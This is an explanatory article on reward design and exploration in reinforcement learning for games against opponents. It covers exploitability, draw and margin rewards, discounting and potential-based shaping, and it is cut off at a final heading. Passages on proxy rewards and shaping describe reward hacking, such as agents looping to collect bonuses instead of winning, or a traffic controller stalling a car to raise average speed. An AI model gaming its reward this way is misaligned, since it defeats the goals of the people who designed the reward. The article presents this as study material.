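# Reward design and exploration in reinforcement learning against opponents and chance

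## How an agent learns from reward against an opponent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. It learns what actions are worth by taking them, without being shown the right move. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

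Before training starts, the designer makes two choices that shape the result. One is the reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The other is the exploration rule, which determines how and how often the agent tries actions that do not yet look best.

### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, such as the position on a board. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

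The agent maximises the expected return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. If the task has a known last step, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$, which makes a slow win worth as much as a quick one. In this sense, the discount factor is part of the reward design.

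The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. A small example comes from Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. A corridor has three cells, and a step along it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent in the middle cell that always steps right has the value

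$$V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V,$$

which gives $V = 0.976$. From the left-hand cell the value is 0.857. The slippery floor lowers both numbers, but stepping right is the best action in both cells however the agent's luck runs.

### Two ways to improve a policy

Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy and corrects one estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

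The bracket is the difference between the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the old estimate. The step size $\eta$ sets how much of that gap to close. For example, suppose the agent is in the middle cell of the corridor, with every estimate at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$. A successful step right gives a reward of 1 and raises the estimate for that action to 0.5. On the next try the agent slips and gets no reward. The new target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the estimate drops to 0.475. Over many tries, good and bad luck average out. In a task small enough for a table of values, the estimates converge to the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Larger tasks need a neural network instead of a table, and Murphy warns that Q-learning may then diverge.

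Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A network with parameters $\theta$ outputs the probability of each action, and training moves $\theta$ along an estimated gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over a batch of recorded steps, and $\hat A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The batch contains only actions that the policy produced, so if training lowers an action's probability close to zero too early, that action hardly ever appears in the batch and the policy has little chance to relearn it.

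*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a policy gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of data. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, from its value before those updates. This clipping discourages large changes but does not forbid them, so PPO does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

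### Three forms of exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover that another is better. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration: with probability $\epsilon$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the best-looking one. With $|A|$ actions to choose from, this gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/|A| & \text{for the best-looking action} \\ \epsilon/|A| & \text{for each of the others.} \end{cases}$$

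The rule ignores how far apart the estimates are. A hopeless action gets as many trials as a close second. Softmax exploration, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann exploration, takes the gaps into account:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness of a softmax policy, which is almost greedy when $\tau$ is near zero and almost uniform when $\tau$ is high. Murphy compares softmax with epsilon-greedy on a choice between two actions, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$. When the estimates are 4 and 6, epsilon-greedy takes the worse action 5 per cent of the time and softmax takes it 12 per cent of the time. When they are 4.9 and 5.1, the figure for epsilon-greedy is still 5 per cent, but for softmax it rises to 45. If a little more experience reverses the order of two such close estimates, the probability of the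 action that was worse jumps from 5 to 95 per cent under epsilon-greedy, but under softmax it only rises from just below one half to just above. Whether softmax treats two estimates as close depends on the temperature. At $\tau = 10$, it splits its choices between estimates of 4 and 6 as evenly as it split them between 4.9 and 5.1 at $\tau = 1$. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on a softmax policy as dividing the temperature by ten, so a designer who rescales the reward also changes the exploration, perhaps without meaning to.

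The entropy bonus is the usual choice with policy gradients. Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

With three actions it is 0 for a deterministic choice, about 0.39 for probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and about 1.10, its maximum, for a uniform choice. Schulman and colleagues add this quantity, times a coefficient, to the objective that PPO maximises:

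$$\text{objective} = \text{expected reward term} + c\,H(\pi(\cdot|s))$$

The entropy bonus changes what the agent optimises, while epsilon-greedy only changes how it collects data, and this difference matters a good deal once there are opponents. Under epsilon-greedy, the Q-learning update takes the maximum over next actions, so the estimates describe play without the random moves, and the designer can switch $\epsilon$ off after training. With an entropy bonus, the objective itself favours randomness. For a single decision with known action values, the policy that maximises expected value plus $c$ times entropy is exactly the softmax policy with temperature $c$. Training therefore moves the agent towards a random policy for as long as the bonus stays in the objective.

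An exploration schedule is a plan for how the amount of exploration changes during training. For example, a designer might lower $\epsilon$ linearly from 1 to 0.05 over the first million steps and then hold it there, or keep it constant throughout. Early in training, the agent's estimates are nearly useless, so random actions do little harm. Later, the same randomness is more harmful, since a constant $\epsilon$ makes the agent keep trying actions it has long known to be bad. Murphy notes that lowering $\epsilon$ to zero over time fixes this. Temperatures can follow a schedule too. *Q-Learning with Differential Entropy of Q-Tables* (2020) gradually reduces the temperature $T$ in its experiments so that the agent acts more greedily. Choosing how fast to reduce exploration is hard, because an agent that stops exploring too early settles on whatever looked best on little evidence.

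### When the opponent learns too

In the corridor, the probability of slipping stays the same throughout training, so there is one best policy and more data brings the agent closer to it. A deterministic policy is always good enough in such an environment. The expected return of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of the actions' expected returns, so it can't exceed that of the best action.

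A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to multiple players. In each state, all players choose actions at the same time, their joint choice determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward. A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to zero, so in a two-player game one player's gain is the other's loss.

Garrido-Merchán shows that if the opponent never changes its policy, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the opponent's choices act like another source of chance. The best policy in that process is the best response to this opponent. For example, suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, paper gives an average reward of 0.25 per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. The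 best response is therefore to always play paper, and an agent that explores even a little will find it.

If the opponent also learns, it responds to the agent's repeated use of paper by switching to scissors, and the agent's best action becomes its worst. The agent's estimates were correct for the opponent's earlier strategy but no longer apply. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not cover this case because it assumes that rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the problem comes from this assumption, not from how the algorithm is implemented. It arises whenever several agents learn at once, including in self-play, where the agent plays against its current or an earlier version of itself and training can go in cycles.

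A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted two-player zero-sum stochastic game has such an equilibrium and that its value, the return the first player can secure against any opponent, is unique. This gives training a fixed target even though the opponent's policy keeps changing, but it does not by itself provide a learning rule that reaches the target.

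### Exploitability

Measuring progress towards that target takes care, because the score in a match depends on both players. Garrido-Merchán works through a game that switches back and forth between two states, with a discount factor of 0.9. In one state the players play matching pennies, where the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the other, the first player's payoffs are 0 and 3 for its first action and 2 and −1 for its second, depending on the opponent's action. With one pair of fixed policies, the first player's return from the matching-pennies state is 6.71. The value of the game from that state is only 4.74, so the opponent was playing badly. The first player was also playing worse than its score suggests. It took its first action 80 per cent of the time in both states, and the same calculation gives that policy a return of about −1.26 against a best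 response.

Exploitability puts a number on this weakness. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ in a two-player zero-sum game as

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\,\max_{\mu} J(\mu, \pi_2) \;-\; \min_{\nu} J(\pi_1, \nu)\,\Bigr],$$

where $J$ is the expected return of player 1, and player 2 receives its negative. The maximum runs over every policy $\mu$ open to player 1, and the minimum over every policy $\nu$ open to player 2. The first term is what the best possible player 1 earns against $\pi_2$. The second is what is left to $\pi_1$ when the best possible player 2 has done its worst. Half the difference is therefore the average winnings of a best response that takes each seat half the time. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is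 a Nash equilibrium, and then no opponent can do better than break even across the two seats. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games even a low positive exploitability tends to go with reliable wins in practice.

The formula is easy to work out by hand for rock-paper-scissors. If the agent always plays rock, in either seat, a best response plays paper and wins every game. The first term is then 1, the second is −1, and the exploitability is 1, the highest that the payoffs allow. Always playing paper or always playing scissors gives the same exploitability. If the agent instead plays each action with probability one third, it wins, loses and draws a third of the games each on average, whatever the opponent does, so both terms and the exploitability are 0. The opponent that played rock half the time has an exploitability of 0.25.

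Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors is safe, but it doesn't exploit a predictable opponent. It breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, although paper would win every time. Some games require an uneven split. In the second state of Garrido-Merchán's example, the opponent's equilibrium policy takes its first action two thirds of the time. The payoffs determine these proportions, so changing the reward can change how random the best play is.

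Randomness can be part of the solution as well as a way of learning, and the three forms of exploration are not equally good at producing it. If an epsilon-greedy agent favours rock, the best response is still to play paper, which earns an average of $1-\epsilon$ a game. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent's exploitability is therefore 0.9. Adding a few random moves to a deterministic policy barely protects it, and that protection disappears once the schedule brings $\epsilon$ to zero. A softmax policy with equal estimates for the three actions plays uniformly, and an entropy bonus pushes a policy towards uniform play. The need for randomness comes from simultaneous moves or hidden information. In a game like chess, where the players take turns and see the whole board, a deterministic policy can be optimal.

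Computing exact exploitability takes a lot of computation in large games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do it for five games with millions of distinct situations, including a version of Liar's Dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see the whole board. For much larger games, researchers mostly report results against a chosen set of opponents. These results are harder to interpret because agent A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A.

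A policy can also be strong by all of these measures and still disappoint its designer. Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. An agent may collect points without finishing the game, for example, if the reward function rewards points. The choice of reward or exploration schedule can therefore affect both the agent's strength and which of the many ways of scoring well it ends up using. Strength here means how well the agent scores against opponents or chance and how much a best response could win from it.

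## What rewards for winning, drawing and losing teach

Designers often reward a game-playing agent only at the end of the game, with $W$ for a win, $D$ for a draw and $L$ for a loss. This sparse reward does not specify a style of play, but its three values determine how much risk the agent takes and, together with the discount factor, how much it hurries.

Some changes to the rewards don't affect how policies rank. Suppose every game lasts the same number of steps, and the designer multiplies all three rewards by a positive number $a$ and then adds a constant $b$. Every policy's average reward changes from $E$ to $aE + b$, so the ranking stays the same. The usual chess scoring of 1, ½ and 0 therefore has the same best policy as 1, 0 and −1. Changing only $D$, however, can change the ranking.

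### The value of a draw

Suppose the agent can take a certain draw or gamble on a line of play that wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses. The gamble is better when

$$pW + (1-p)L > D, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{D-L}{W-L}.$$

With rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a gamble that ends in either a win or a loss has a higher expected reward than a certain draw if its chance of winning is above 1/2. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, as in most football leagues, the threshold is 1/3. A gamble that wins 40 per cent of the time has an expected reward of −0.2 under the first scheme, less than the 0 for a draw, and 1.2 under the second, more than the 1 for a draw. If the gamble can also end in a draw, it is better than a certain draw when the ratio of wins to losses exceeds $(D-L)/(W-D)$, where $W$, $D$ and $L$ are the rewards for winning, drawing and losing.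 This means more than one win per loss under 1/0/−1, but only more than one win for every two losses under 3/1/0.

The football scheme also makes the game non-zero-sum. A decisive game is worth three points in total and a draw two, and no rescaling can make these totals equal. Two agents that take turns winning average 1.5 points each per game, while two that always draw get 1 each. In self-play, both sides can therefore gain by cooperating, and the exploitability measure for zero-sum games no longer applies.

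AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trained on rewards of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and maximised the expected outcome, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The reward for a draw matters more as play gets stronger, at least in chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), AlphaZero played itself at several variants of chess, with 10,000 games of each at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. The share of draws rose with thinking time in every variant.

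A program can also revalue draws after training if its network predicts wins, draws and losses separately. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has done this since February 2019, according to the project's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). For example, suppose one move leads to a win, draw or loss with probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent, and another with 45, 20 and 35. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first move scores 0.20 and the second 0.10. If the engine lowers the draw to −0.5, the scores become −0.10 and 0, and it picks the riskier second move. Chess programmers call a setting that discourages draws against weaker players "contempt". Leela's version uses the gap between the players' Elo ratings, which predicts their expected scores. In Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the user enters an opponent rated 400 points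 lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 91 per cent, and the engine looks for sharper play.

### Discounting and the length of the game

With a discount factor below 1, the time at which the game ends matters too. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of +1 and −1. A rush wins 60 per cent of games and finishes at step 50. A patient plan wins 90 per cent and finishes at step 200. From the start of the game they are worth

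$$\text{rush: } (0.6-0.4)\times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.121, \qquad \text{patient plan: } (0.9-0.1)\times 0.99^{200} \approx 0.107.$$

The agent learns to rush, and loses 40% of its games instead of 10%. More training won't correct this, because rushing maximises the discounted reward. The two plans have equal discounted rewards when $\gamma^{150} = 1/4$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.991. At 0.995 the patient plan is better, with a discounted reward of 0.294 compared with 0.156 for rushing.

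When games differ in length, adding a constant to the outcome rewards can change which plan the agent prefers. If the designer keeps $\gamma = 0.995$ but gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the rush is worth 0.467 and the patient plan 0.330, so the agent rushes again. With +1 and −1, delay shrinks both the reward for winning and the penalty for losing. With 1 and 0, losing carries no penalty, so delay can only lower the agent's return.

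A plain win-or-loss reward without discounting gives the agent no reason to finish a game. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues tested this in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019), using a small game with two chess kings on a board of three columns and nine rows. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side, and the game is a draw after 180 moves. They trained agents with AlphaZero's method and, after every 25 games of self-play, matched them against a perfect player for 18 games. Agents trained with rewards of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win went through a long phase of delaying games until they timed out. At the end of training, they still didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Agents whose reward for a win fell steadily with the game's length soon played perfectly.

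The test scored speed, which favoured the agents that trained on speed. But the timeouts hurt the plain-reward agents even on the measure they had trained on, because possible wins became draws. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a reward with no numbers to tune, which scores each result by the share of recent training games that ended worse. Agents trained with it needed a slow start with random play and then learned quickly.

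### Winning by more

In Go, the player with more points wins, so a designer could reward points instead of the win. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, maximised its chance of winning, so a win by half a point was as good as a win by twenty. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) note in *Leela Zero Score* that this led AlphaGo to play inferior moves late in the game.

Rewarding the margin changes which risks an agent takes. Suppose an agent can either win by 1 point for certain or take a gamble that wins by 20 points 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The gamble has an average margin of +8, so an agent rewarded by the margin takes it and loses 40 per cent of games it could have won. Pasqualini and colleagues saw similar play when they trained a version of the open-source program Leela Zero on a 9×9 board with the final points difference as its reward.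 In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to enlarge a narrow lead and lost the game, and it avoided sacrificing stones. A strong amateur beat it in 14 games out of 15.

Training stalled after 1.4 million games of self-play, about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses. A program that far behind would win about one game in 5,600. Overreaching may account for only part of the gap, because the points reward also changed what the network had to predict and forced the designers to drop shortcuts for ending games. The result also comes from a single run on a small board.

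KataGo, another open-source Go program, rewards both the win and the margin. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the utility of a final margin $x$ as

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the margin the network expects when the search begins. The coefficient $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens out, so the second term always stays between $-c$ and $c$. With $c = 0.5$, even the narrowest win is worth more than 0.5 and the narrowest loss less than −0.5. On a 19×19 board with $x_0 = 0$, the certain win by 1 point is worth about 1.02 and the gamble about 0.29, so KataGo would take the win. The purpose of the extra term was better analysis for human players and better play in handicap games, where one side starts with an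 advantage.

### Penalties and time limits

Designers who want quick play, or play that uses few actions, sometimes give the agent a penalty for every step or action. Without discounting, a penalty of $k$ per step lowers the value of the rush above to $0.2 - 50k$ and that of the patient plan to $0.8 - 200k$, so the agent prefers to rush once $k$ exceeds 0.004. With a penalty of that size, the agent may also do best to lose on purpose. If it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a game with 200 steps to go, playing on is worth $-0.4 - 0.8 = -1.2$, while losing at once is worth $-1$.

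A heavier penalty for losing raises the draw threshold, the share of decisive games a player must expect to win before it prefers playing for a win to taking a draw. If the reward for losing, $L$, drops from −1 to −2 while a win is still worth 1 and a draw 0, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Two evenly matched players each expect to win only half of their decisive games, so both prefer a draw.

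*MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford by Wang and Soatto, reports passive play of this kind. It uses a simplified version of a wargame from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An attacker and a defender simultaneously allocate limited resources over 20 turns. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, then against saved earlier versions of the other side. Under the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attacker rose from below 300 Elo to nearly 1,600, and the defender from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000.

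Wang and Soatto then added either an extra penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for taking actions, without changing the game's rules. With either change, the agents explored less and many more games timed out. In several runs, both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid fighting. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards caution and that the added penalties rewarded it a second time. Their evidence is limited, because they don't state the size of the penalties and the agents under the altered rewards never improved steadily. The runs therefore don't show whether passive play had become the best strategy or training had simply failed.

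Time limits affect how much risk an agent should take, even if the reward stays the same. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that must advance nine places to reach an exit, for a reward of 1. At each step, waiting in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode. With plenty of time, waiting is safer. With exactly nine steps left, waiting succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time and overtaking about 13 per cent. An agent trained with PPO learned to switch between waiting and overtaking when it could see the time remaining. Without that information, it settled on an inferior fixed strategy, which varied with the random seed.

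DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for the board game Stratego, shows how much an agent can rely on an input that tracks how close the game is to a draw. It sometimes moved a piece back and forth to threaten an opponent's piece, and some games that it could have won ended in draws. Its network receives a number $r$ that rises from 0 to 1 as the game approaches a draw for lack of attacks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the designers replaced $r$ with $1-(1-r)^{\alpha}$ after training, to make the agent play more eagerly without retraining it. With $\alpha = 2$, for instance, the network receives 0.75 when the game is halfway to the draw. The designers also restricted the agent's repeated threats.

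The score for an unfinished game also matters. In the chess tests in *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary draw earns half a point, but a game that reaches the move limit counts as a loss. A player about to run out of moves therefore gets $L$ if it doesn't gamble, so the threshold falls to 0 and any chance of winning is worth taking. The players were language models that wrote tools for themselves between games. Their weights did not change, so the scoring rule could affect their play only through those tools and their reasoning.

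### Reward scale and temperature

Once the training objective includes an entropy bonus, rescaling the rewards changes the best policy, as it does with softmax exploration. Multiplying the rewards by $a$ has the same effect as dividing the coefficient $c$ by $a$, since $aE + cH = a\left(E + \frac{c}{a}\,H\right)$. Suppose the agent chooses between a certain draw and a gamble that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The gamble is worth 0.2 more than the draw. The best policy gambles 88 per cent of the time with $c = 0.1$, but only 55 per cent with $c = 1$. With rewards of 10, 0 and −10 and $c = 1$, it again gambles 88 per cent of the time. In every case, the agent gambles more often than not if its chance of winning is above 1/2, but it favours the better option more strongly when the rewards are larger relative to $c$. When both players learn, changing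 this ratio also shifts the equilibrium.

The chess scoring of 1, ½ and 0 is therefore no longer equivalent to 1, 0 and −1. It halves the gap between the two choices, so with $c = 0.1$ the agent gambles 73 per cent of the time instead of 88. Adding a constant still doesn't affect this choice, because it cancels out of the softmax formula. Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in every batch, which largely cancels the designer's multiplier.

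Discounting shrinks the reward relative to the bonus. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap of 2 between a win and a loss is worth only 0.27 when the end is 200 steps away, so the same $c$ leaves the policy more random in the opening than in the endgame. Some algorithms also count the entropy of future steps as part of the return, which can reward the policy for prolonging the game. With three actions and $c = 0.01$, 200 steps of random play earn a bonus of up to 2.2 before discounting, more than the gap between a win and a loss.

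### Learning to avoid bombs in Pommerman

Randomness during training can also change how good an action looks. Pommerman is a version of the video game Bomberman in which four players move around an 11×11 board. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, and its flames can kill anyone in range, including that player. Players need bombs to clear a path and kill opponents. *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the environment, notes that placing bombs is strongly correlated with losing but is also necessary for winning.

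In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that an agent that places a bomb and then moves at random has about a 40 per cent chance of killing itself on a typical starting board, and a 16 per cent chance even on an empty one. In a long corridor, only one of roughly two million possible move sequences leads to safety. An agent that must use eight bombs to reach its opponents, with a 40 per cent risk each time, survives less than 2 per cent of the time.

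With rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a Pommerman agent that never places a bomb can still draw. Its low estimate of the value of placing a bomb is correct as long as it doesn't know how to retreat. But it can learn to retreat only by placing bombs, and each fatal attempt makes it less likely to try again. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (2018) describes never placing bombs as a common local optimum, which means that small changes to the policy don't improve it.

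Gao and colleagues measured the failure to learn, but not how often agents placed bombs. They trained PPO agents against opponents that stood still. After five days and 5,000 iterations of 80 games each, the agents had not won once, even with small intermediate rewards, such as 0.5 for killing an opponent. PPO learned the task when a module removed moves certain to end in death. The resulting agents won about 40 per cent of games against three copies of SimpleAgent, the rule-based player supplied with the environment. A player as good as SimpleAgent would win about 25 per cent.

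Removing the suicides left other problems. In Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' *Skynet* (2019), agents with a similar filter trained against opponents that dodged at random and never placed bombs. The agents won fewer than 20 per cent of games and drew nearly all the rest for a reward of 0, which gave them little to learn from. In the same study, an agent without bombs could beat SimpleAgent by blocking its escape from its own bomb. That policy earned the full reward for winning but failed against other kinds of opponent.

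### Proxy rewards and more capable agents

In many tasks outside games, the designer can't measure success directly and rewards a proxy instead. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as agents get better at maximising the proxy. They built nine proxies across simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the intended reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

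The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly as a new kind of behaviour appeared. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the controlled car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

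Longer training could do similar damage. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the intended reward rose at first and then fell. Even a strong correlation between proxy and intended reward didn't prevent failure, and most of the failures occurred despite a positive correlation. Greater capability sometimes helped. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. Four of the nine proxies did no harm at any size tested, so the outcome depended on what each proxy left out.

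Later theoretical work describes the problem in terms of temperature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which concerns models trained on human preferences, splits the reward into two parts:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is true quality and $s$ is a feature that people happened to reward but that has no value in use. Training multiplies the probability of each output by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. For example, take $\alpha = 0.7$ and two outputs that start out equally likely. One has $q = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0.70. The other has $q = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.86. At $\lambda = 1$ the model picks the worse output 54 per cent of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it does so 96 per cent of the time. The average reward rises, and the average true quality falls from 0.89 to 0.81.

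## Intermediate rewards and when they change the game

With a sparse reward, an agent gets feedback only at the end of the game, and that feedback doesn't show which of several hundred moves decided the result. An untrained agent may also win so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards for captured pieces, gained territory or other signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. This can speed up learning, but it can also let the agent collect more reward from some other activity than from winning.

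Suppose a win is worth 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent captures a flag. The opponent can take the flag back, and an agent that lets this happen can capture it again every two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop for ever is worth

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

from the moment of the first capture. An immediate win is worth only 1, so the best policy never finishes the game, and more training just makes the agent better at the loop. The designer would have to cut the bonus below 0.02 to make an immediate win worth more. At a discount factor of 0.999, the limit would be 0.002. Self-play makes the loop easier to sustain if the opponent earns the same bonus for retaking the flag, because both sides then gain by passing it back and forth.

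### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. To build a reward of that form, the designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in the score at every step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

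This is potential-based shaping. In the flag game, let the potential be 0.1 while the agent holds the flag and 0 otherwise. Capturing the flag now gives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0 = 0.099$. Losing it one step later gives $0.99 \times 0 - 0.1 = -0.1$, which is −0.099 when discounted to the time of the capture. The two rewards sum to exactly zero, however often the agent repeats the loop.

The same cancellation happens on every path through a game. Over an episode that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

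$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same, even with a poorly chosen potential that may slow learning.

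Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, adding a potential difference is the only change that is safe in every Markov decision process. Any other addition can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### The guarantee for games

In a game, a bonus for one player can change how the others play. Suppose the first player in matching pennies, who wants the coins to match, gets an extra 0.4 for every choice of heads. If the opponent kept choosing heads half the time, the first player would always choose heads, and the opponent would then switch to tails. At the new equilibrium, the first player still mixes evenly, but the opponent chooses heads only 40 per cent of the time. In the original game, without the bonus, a first player who always chooses tails would beat this opponent by an average of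 0.2 per game.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. This form of shaping adds $F_i(s,s') = \gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$ to each player $i$'s original reward. The theorem covers any number of players, and each can have a different potential $\Phi_i$. A designer can therefore shape only one player's reward by setting the other players' potentials to 0 everywhere.

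The proof starts from the definition of an equilibrium, in which player $i$'s policy gives at least as high an expected action value in each state as any alternative when the other players' policies are fixed. Subtracting $\Phi_i(s)$ from all of player $i$'s action values in state $s$ changes every policy's expected value there by the same amount, because each policy's probabilities sum to one. Lu and colleagues show that the resulting values are the action values of the shaped game, so any equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the shaped game, and vice versa.

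Shaping only one player's reward in a zero-sum game means the rewards no longer add up to zero. The equilibria don't change, because each player's best responses stay the same, but exploitability should still be computed from the original reward. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so it doesn't change softmax policies either, and an agent with an entropy bonus has the same best response with or without it.

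For the converse, Lu and colleagues built a three-state game in which one player chooses between going directly to the last state and taking a detour through the middle one. The other players' actions have no effect. Suppose the direct route earns 0.1 more than the detour in the original game, and the shaping adds 0.2 more in total to the detour than to the direct route. The detour is then better by 0.1. Potential-based shaping can't change which route is better, because it adds the same total to both. Any other form of added reward changes the equilibrium in at least one game.

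### Conditions that break in practice

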